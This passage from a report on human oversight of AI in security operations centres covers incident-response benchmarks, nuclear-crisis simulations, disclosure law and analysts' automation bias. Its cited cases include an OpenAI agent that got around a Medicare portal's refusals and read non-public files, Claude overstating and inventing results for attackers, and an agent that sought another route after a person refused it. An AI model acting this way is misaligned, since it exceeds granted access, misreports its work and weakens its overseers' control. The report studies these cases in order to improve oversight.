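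Persistence, meaning the hidden ways back in that an intruder leaves behind, matters to a director who is deciding when to reopen. If the intruder left five and the AI's report lists only three, restarting production based on that report may start the incident again. The director should ask what the investigators searched and what they could not check, as well as what they found.

Other studies report faster or more reliable recovery. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes AI agents that plan a recovery using a digital twin, a working software copy of the network. Their recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading language models. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) recovered 23% faster than the systems it was compared with, although the paper lists more realistic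 time estimates among the improvements its evaluation needs.

These scores measure whether a network recovers and how quickly. The fastest plan might wipe a server that the police need as evidence, or restore the payroll system while customers wait for medicine. None of the three studies requires a model to make such choices. Newer models would probably score higher on all three, but that would only be evidence of better preparation.

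### Crisis simulations

The closest experiments on strategic choice come from simulated military crises. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a conflict. In those 76, a model advising a nuclear-armed state chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

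All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when they advised North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

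A leader who asks a model for advice only once will not see this variation. The researchers used a setting that lets a model's wording and choices vary between runs. A stricter setting would make the answers agree more often, but they would be no better founded. The benchmark also had no correct answers to compare the advice with, and Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be sensible. The benchmark therefore measures how stable the advice is and provides little evidence of whether it is good.

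In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states over many turns. The models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but none ever accommodated the other side or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

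Studies from 2024 had already found that older models escalated suddenly in war games and could be more aggressive than human experts. The later results make it harder to attribute those findings to weak models. It is uncertain whether they apply to a company under attack, because a ransomware negotiation has different stakes and most of these simulations offered options that no company has.

As a simple precaution, an incident team can put the same question to its model five times, changing the order of the options and describing the company's position in calmer or more alarming words. If the recommendation changes, the team should use the model's list of options and ignore its ranking. If it doesn't change, the model is consistent, but the team still has to judge the argument.

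Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that AI models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. A chief executive who chooses from three options in effect accepts an earlier decision to leave out others, so the incident team should ask each adviser for options before showing them the AI's list.

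### Decisions that attackers kept for themselves

Attackers also have to divide work between people and AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data.

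People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials on particularly sensitive systems, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, which required five to twenty minutes of human attention.

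The operators gave approval at steps where a mistake would have done serious damage. Scanning the wrong server wastes a little time, but a clumsy break-in can reveal the whole operation. The operators also had reason to check Claude's results, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery.

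For defenders, the case is evidence that a few well-placed approvals need not slow an operation much. The approvals may not have been careful, though, since a two-minute review of four hours' work could easily be a formality. The attackers could also pause whenever they liked, which a company with ransomware on its network cannot do. The evidence comes from a single campaign, described by the company whose product the attackers used, and there is no account from the attackers of why they kept those decisions.

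The campaign also shows how hard it is to name an attacker. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks, calls it a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious about both the link to China and the state's role. A victim that repeated the stronger wording would be accusing a government, and would gain little by doing so during the incident because its staff would isolate the same computers either way.

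### When to tell the victim

The decision to disclose is harder to postpone, as OpenAI found in Australia. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get figures from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

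| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
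| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he also told the inquiry, "Our response here was not good enough," and said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

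Waiting for facts can be reasonable, because an early notice may be wrong or may alert an intruder who is still inside. The second risk did not apply here, because the intruder was OpenAI's own agent. Services Australia had not detected the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have done so without the email. The agent had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during those 29 days.

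On the day OpenAI recorded the incident, an AI could have drafted a useful notice that named the portal, the date and the method, and said that the review of patient data was unfinished. OpenAI already uses its models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. But better analysis could not settle whether to send an incomplete notice, because that depends on how the company weighs embarrassment and possible error against another organisation's safety.

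The agency's side of the arrangement also failed. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator until the ninth day after the email. Software that reads such an inbox could have phoned the duty officer within minutes. OpenAI should also have called a named person and asked for confirmation.

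The direct harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

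OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government. Albanese said in November that Australia would make such reports compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the recommendation behind the announcement was only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

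### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can be enough.

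These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most SOC tools probably fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a rule by itself. This one also deals only with infrastructure, so a tool that monitors employees' behaviour to find malicious insiders might still qualify as high-risk under the annex's section on employment.

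Reporting deadlines affect far more organisations:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and food | An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notice |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 33 and 34 (EU) | Organisations responsible for personal data | The regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The people themselves without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
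| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US) | Critical infrastructure operators covered by the final rule | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident has happened, and 24 hours after paying a ransom. The duty begins only when the final rule takes effect |

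Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act. A SOC that merely uses a model has no duties under Article 55. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) gives deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, but those come from a voluntary code of practice. Fortune also reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

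Several of these deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or decides that it is material. A person has to make that judgement and record the time, because an AI's unconfirmed alert is weak evidence of awareness, and waiting for certainty could breach the law. If a 72-hour limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, its notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it sent one. The AI Act's dates have already moved once, so a company's lawyers should check the current official texts before putting any deadline in an incident plan.

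### Deciding before the incident

People usually have enough time to make strategic decisions during an incident. A company has a day to send an early warning under NIS2, ransom demands usually allow days, and naming an attacker can wait for months. Supporters of full autonomy object that people are too slow to make these decisions, and that objection is strong for shutting systems down during a fast attack such as ransomware.

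Leaders can decide before an incident which actions they authorise and under which conditions. The executive who signs the authorisation then makes the strategic decision with time to take advice, and the AI only detects when the conditions are met. Accountability is also clearer than if an analyst had improvised at night, because the executive answers for the result.

Governments have begun to recommend parts of this. In guidance on AI-enabled attacks, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for these risks. It also asks boards to accept in advance that internet-facing services may be briefly unavailable because of urgent repairs, including repairs that go wrong. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends applying security updates automatically where the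 effect on operations is low. In both cases, the organisation accepts a known risk before anyone is under pressure. RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers, summarises similar advice that cyber security leaders need the authority to respond as well as the resources.

A workable authorisation states a condition that software can observe, such as "if two servers start encrypting files within ten minutes". A vague condition such as "in a serious attack" leaves the AI to decide what is serious. The authorisation also limits the action, names the person the system must call, and specifies what happens if nobody answers. These requirements are safeguards, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that automated actions without adequate safeguards can open new ways to attack an organisation.

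Leaders can prepare the other decisions to different degrees. They can allow the head of legal to send an early warning without waiting for the chief executive. They can also settle who may talk to the attackers and rule out payment in some circumstances. But they should wait until the incident to approve any payment, because that decision depends on what the attackers took and whether the backups work.

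The disadvantage of deciding early is that nobody yet knows the details of the incident. A rule that cuts off a hospital's network might be right on most nights but disastrous during an operation that depends on the network. The people who run the affected systems therefore have to help write the exceptions, and the executive should review the authorisation whenever those systems change.

### A ransomware alert at 3 a.m.

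A hypothetical dairy company in the EU has an office network linked to a factory network. The factory can run for four hours without the link. The board has authorised the AI to isolate any server that is rapidly encrypting files, and to cut the link if two servers do this within ten minutes. If nobody renews the cut within an hour, the link stays down and the system phones the chief executive. The AI may not stop the production line, delete anything or contact the attackers.

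| Time | What runs automatically | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | A detector reports that a file server is encrypting hundreds of files a minute, and the AI isolates it | |
| 03:01 | The AI sees the same activity on a second server and isolates that too | |
| 03:02 | The AI cuts the link to the factory and phones the duty analyst and the incident lead | |
| 03:06 | The AI saves the logs and lists every computer the two servers contacted | The analyst finds a ransom note, confirms the attack and approves disabling the administrator account that the attackers used |
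| 03:12 | The system calls a deputy if anyone fails to answer within five minutes | The incident lead wakes the head of operations and the head of legal |
| 03:20 | The AI produces a one-page summary with the evidence attached | The incident lead checks the log entries that matter most |
| 03:30 | | The head of operations decides what to do about production |
| 03:55 | The system gives a warning that the hour is nearly over | The incident lead renews the cut |
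| 04:30 | The AI drafts an early warning for the authorities | The head of legal records 03:06 as the time the company became aware |
| 07:00 | The AI restores a sample of the backups on a separate machine | The chief executive decides not to answer the ransom demand until the test is finished |

The hard decision, at 03:30, is whether to stop the line. The logs show that a factory computer exchanged data with the second server at 02:51, nine minutes before the first alert. The computer may be infected, and it can change the temperature at which the factory heats the milk. The AI's summary gives two options. Stopping the line at once would waste €60,000 of milk, while letting it run could send unsafe milk to shops if the attackers have changed the settings.

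The head of operations adds a third option and chooses it. The line will stop for cleaning at 04:10 anyway, and until then an engineer can read the temperature from a gauge that isn't connected to any network. If the reading is wrong, the engineer stops the line by hand and the company destroys the batch. Another dairy can take the morning's deliveries for about €10,000. The AI could not have proposed this option, because nobody had recorded the gauge or the arrangement with the other dairy in a system it could read.

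The AI had isolated both servers and cut the link by 03:02, so her half-hour did not give the attackers more time on those connections. The threshold for automatic containment was low because a false alarm would have done little harm. If the cause had been a faulty backup program, the company would have lost the use of two servers and a link that the factory could do without for several hours.

The early warning is due by 03:06 the next morning. The head of legal sends it at nine, with the factory computer listed as unconfirmed. The fuller notice follows within 72 hours of 03:06. Ransomware that makes personal data unavailable can also count as a personal data breach, so she counts the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach from the same time.

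If neither the head of operations nor her deputy responds by 03:40, the authorisation could require the night engineer to stop the line at the next safe point, whatever it costs. The company can check the telephone numbers by calling them one night without warning.

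## Designing a review that catches the AI's errors

Requiring a person's approval protects an organisation only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. People often fail to notice, for reasons that psychologists described decades before security operations centres began using language models.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". An operator who used to run the plant all day now takes over only when something unusual happens. That is the hardest part of the job, and the operator must now do it without the daily practice that made it manageable.

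Bainbridge argued that skill and knowledge both fade without use. The loss was hard to see in early automated plants because their operators had learned the work by hand. SOCs may be in the same position today. Senior analysts learned what an attack looks like by closing thousands of harmless alerts, and an AI now closes many such alerts before a junior analyst sees them.

It is still unclear how quickly analysts lose skill. Tariq and colleagues reported a learning effect when people moved from judging cases with a model to judging them alone, which suggests that people can also learn from an assistant. But each person in their phishing test judged only six emails in half an hour, while Bainbridge was concerned with skill loss over years.

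She also doubted that people could supervise a machine that rarely fails. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automation bias adds to the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that it leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things the machine did not flag (errors of omission). For example, an analyst might isolate a healthy server because the AI called it infected, or overlook an intrusion because the AI raised no concern.

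The effort of checking explains much of why reviewers miss an AI's errors. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) discusses a theory that would account for this, in which people skip a check when the effort outweighs what they expect to lose by following the AI. If the theory is right, making checks easier should help more than telling people to be careful.

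Trained people may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice from an AI, after adjustment for other differences. A SOC therefore needs evidence from analysts, and can't assume that they behave like paid online study participants.

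### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional security analysts to test an AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Each analyst judged 25 real emails, with screenshots, links and attachments to examine. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

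- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had marked malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 got the same order as the second group, but nobody told them about the AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one attack with the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email with the verdict "malicious". The false verdicts came with believable explanations, such as one taken from a genuine Microsoft 365 message and attached to an imitation of it.

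The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the AI's verdict. The analysts without AI never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts shown the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly marked malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly marked benign | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 54% | 48% |
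| Attack, wrongly marked benign | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. They were not significantly more likely to accept a false "malicious" verdict, and they spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the AI's malicious verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one such false alarm, and the data are also compatible with an increase of around 25 percentage points in this type of error.

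Some of the extra misses may have been a sensible response to the information the analysts had. Bono had told them that 95% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The scoring gave four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so flagging an email raised the expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. An analyst who starts from the 5% chance implied by a "not malicious" verdict needs stronger evidence to reach 20% than one who sees no verdict. The analysts who saw verdicts also wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless emails that the AI had cleared, 14% compared with 35% in the group without AI. But they missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI had missed.

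Three features of the trial make the size of the gap uncertain. The AI's ordering placed every wrongly cleared attack after the flagged emails, and the results on planted errors leave out the group that saw this ordering without the verdicts, so part of the gap could come from the ordering. Bono also made the missed attacks from emails the agent had correctly caught, and the agent's natural mistakes may be harder for people to catch too. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, with $85 for the top tenth and $35 for most of the others, which may have discouraged careful checking.

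### The case for not reviewing benign verdicts

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono calculated the effect on productivity by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the AI's own verdicts on the rest. Assuming the AI makes no errors and about 12% of emails are malicious, analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as those without it. Assuming the AI has 80% precision and recall and 20% of emails are malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails marked benign, and the other 17% came from the verdicts and explanations.

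Analysts who did not see the AI's verdict caught 83% of the same attacks, so the results support hiding the verdict as much as dropping the review. Bono argues that reviewing those emails is a poor use of time because analysts mostly agree with the AI anyway, but that describes a review in which they see its verdict first.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent and benefits if customers trust it to close emails by itself. The trial is still unusually useful because it used professional analysts and random assignment, and it reported the unfavourable 46%. An independent team should repeat it with errors that an AI makes naturally.

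Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and an AI with 80% precision and 80% recall classifies them. It marks 120 emails as malicious, 96 of them correctly, and 880 as benign, including 24 attacks. Analysts who check the 120 flagged emails would confirm about 84 of the 96 attacks in roughly six hours. The table applies the trial's figures to the 880 emails marked benign.

| What analysts do with the 880 emails | Attacks caught, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst time |
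|---|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review all, with the AI's verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Review all, with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |
| Review a random 300, with the verdict hidden | 7 | 100 | 12 hours |
| Review a random 100, with the verdict hidden | 2 | 34 | 4 hours |

The times come from Bono's averages for non-malicious emails, which are 1.8 minutes per email with the AI and 2.4 without. The paper labels these figures as seconds, but only minutes are consistent with its total for a whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 others at 1.8 take 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 that Bono reports.

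Hiding the verdict catches seven more attacks but takes nine more hours. Someone also has to clear the harmless emails that analysts flag. If that takes more than about three minutes per email, showing the verdict takes less staff time per attack caught, although 11 attacks still get through.

Whether to review the 880 emails depends on how much damage a missed attack does. The independent review costs about $2,100 at $60 an hour, and spending ten minutes on each false alarm adds $3,000, which comes to about $255 per attack caught. An organisation that expects more damage than that from the average phishing email should pay for the review if it has the analysts. A team that can review only a limited number of cases a day should check the flagged emails first, since reviewers find four times as many attacks in six hours on those as in 35 hours on the rest.

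The result also depends heavily on the base rate of attacks. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the AI equally good, reviewers would need about 200 hours of independent review for each attack they found among the alerts the AI had labeled benign, which few SOCs could justify for ordinary alerts.

A random sample catches missed attacks only in proportion to its size, but it lets the team estimate how many there are. If the team reviewed 300 emails, it would probably find about seven missed attacks and could estimate that 2–3% of all benign verdicts are wrong. If it reviewed 100, it would expect to find two, and there is about a 9% chance that it would find none and wrongly conclude that the AI was doing well.

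### Hiding the verdict and showing the evidence

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the AI's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites this as a technique that reduces over-reliance, and Bono's figures are consistent with it. The independent answers are also more useful for improving the AI later. However, *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an assistant for investigating alerts, warns that delaying a recommendation can make experienced analysts ignore good advice. The assistant instead presents the evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer.

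Hiding the text of a verdict achieves little if the reviewer can infer it from the queue. In a list sorted by suspicion, a position near the bottom shows that the AI found the case unsuspicious. A SOC that wants independent answers has to shuffle those cases. It also needs a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a second analyst. Based on the trial's figures, more than a third of the emails marked benign would need a second look, so most teams would have to reserve this process for a random sample and for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

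Another option is to put the original evidence next to the AI's summary. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that browses the web. In one task, the user believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a shopping basket, although the browser showed only two. When the task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

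When the researchers tried other displays, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and how the agent had interpreted them. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. In a final test with another 12 people, a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When people using the new display missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old one. The groups were tiny, but a SOC that buys a clearer interface should still check that it improves accuracy as well as speed.

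Screenshots made analysts at the university SOC more willing to use the AI's drafts, but they show only what the AI looked up. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts had to fill a gap in the AI's evidence by hand on 12 of the 108 tickets. The display should therefore also list failed searches and the sources the AI did not consult, since a missing search can hide an attack as effectively as a false statement.

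### Explanations and signs of doubt

An AI's explanations can make reviewers' over-reliance on it worse. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, such as when the AI points out that an account number differs from the one on the last invoice.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation by testing them on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged four simulated alerts with each style.

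| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar, with the reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Novices sometimes accepted the written reasoning uncritically. Explaining what would change the answer, such as "if this address were not on a threat list, the alert would rank lower", made people inspect the case longer but also tired them more. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish that any of the four explanations was better than none. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

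An AI's wording can influence reviewers even when the evidence stays the same. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that people in a simulated SOC accepted recommendations more often when the AI phrased them assertively, and that they began accepting them automatically sooner after a run of confident verdicts. As people came to rely on the AI, they decided faster and disagreed with it less. Other participants, who saw the AI make an early mistake, stayed sceptical after it had improved. This last finding is hard to interpret because the paper also states that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order.

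An AI's expressions of doubt should therefore help reviewers, provided they reflect real uncertainty. If a language model reports the same confidence in every answer, as Canale's small models did, its confidence doesn't help the reviewer decide which answers to check. Chowdhury and Tanvir note that few studies measure how confidence signals change what analysts decide to escalate.

On 26 of the 108 university tickets, analysts deleted the AI's statement that it was uncertain before they filed the report, often with good reason. Fifteen of the alerts that the AI called uncertain and analysts closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students on that network commonly set up. But an auditor who later reads only the final report would not know that the AI had been unsure, so the system should keep the original draft beside the filed version.

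### Fewer and clearer approval requests

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them closely. The best current data come from programmers, whose AI agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they exercise judgement when a decision is worth their attention.

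Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers at work may do better. Independent figures would be useful, because Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with its own automatic check.

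*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a statistically clear difference. The same pattern is likely in a SOC, where an analyst who reads an AI's incident report closely may still approve its request to disable an account without checking it.

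Knowing about the danger did not help either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier use does not seem to explain this, because the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, but the results give little support to the idea that warning reviewers about automation bias is enough. However, developers who inspected the exact changes in the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions without close review.

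The content of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

A SOC can apply both findings by no longer asking analysts to approve harmless actions, such as searching logs, and by rewriting the remaining requests. A tired analyst learns very little from "Run disable-account on svc-backup-02?" A better request would be "Disable the account that runs tonight's backups on 40 servers? You can restore it in two minutes." Ordinary software should look up the number of servers and the time to restore, so that the analyst does not depend on the AI's description of the action.

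In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests from an agent, which then tried another route to the same goal. If an analyst refuses to let an AI isolate the payment server, the system should also block other actions that would cut off payments until the analyst has explained what is allowed. The study's interviews also suggest that people who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so a long run of approvals is a bad reason to give an AI more freedom.

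### Rotation and practice

Bainbridge's half-hour limit and the decline in Anthropic's test both support short turns at reviewing. Neither source tested rotation directly, and the people in Anthropic's test who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who did not, for example by clicking faster throughout. A SOC could start with half-hour turns and lengthen them if reviewers still catch test cases at the end of a turn.

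Analysts also need practice between turns at reviewing. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator instead. In a SOC, that could mean investigating a few alerts from the original logs with the AI switched off. If the team draws those alerts at random from the ones the AI closed, analysts can audit the AI while they practice. A random sample will contain few attacks, so analysts also need exercises based on old incidents, including unfamiliar ones that no written procedure covers.

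Even a practiced analyst needs time to understand a live incident. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst whom the AI wakes at night hasn't had that time. The limits on the AI's actions should leave the analyst time to catch up, and the AI should keep a timeline that the analyst can check against the logs.

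### Testing reviewers with known answers

Reviewers' own confidence is no substitute for a test.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without raising an error message. People were often highly confident when they missed the silent errors. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

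A SOC can run a similar test with seeded cases, which are cases with known answers placed among real ones:

1. Choose past attacks that a full investigation confirmed, and change the names, addresses and dates.
2. Give half of them a false "benign" verdict with a believable reason, and leave the other half without a verdict. Add some harmless cases marked malicious, because a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
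3. Spread the cases across shifts, and across the beginning and end of each turn.
4. Make sure that no decision on a seeded case can change a real system. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the request was dangerous, so approving it did no damage.
5. Give the reviewer the correct answer soon afterwards.

Sixty seeded attacks in a quarter, 30 of each kind, would probably reveal a gap as large as the one in Bono's trial. Managers would learn much less about individuals. If a team catches 25 of 30, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 66% and 93%, and an analyst who saw only five of those attacks might score badly by chance. Managers should use the results to change the review before they use them to judge people.

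Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded cases carry the same risk, which should be smaller if they make up less than about 1% of the queue, staff are told they exist, and the AI's published error rate excludes them. Reviewers also need to treat every case as real, because someone who thinks a case is a test may ignore an actual attack.

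### Sampling closed alerts

Seeded cases measure the reviewers, so to measure the AI's errors on real alerts, a SOC has to draw closed alerts at random and have analysts investigate them fully without seeing the AI's verdict. If a share m of the closed alerts are really attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. A team that investigates 300 alerts and finds no missed attacks can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of closed alerts were attacks. If it finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

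The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every missed attack. If they catch 83% of them, as Bono's independent analysts did, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is about 1.2%.

Even with a limit of 1%, a SOC that closes 100,000 alerts a month could have almost 1,000 attacks among them. If only one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a sample of 300 would probably be clean even if the AI had missed every attack. Showing that attacks make up less than one in 10,000 closed alerts would take about 30,000 clean investigations. A SOC where attacks are this rare should take more of its sample from alerts on important systems or alerts that were hard for the AI to classify, and rely on seeded cases to estimate the share of attacks the AI catches.

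### Signs of a nominal review

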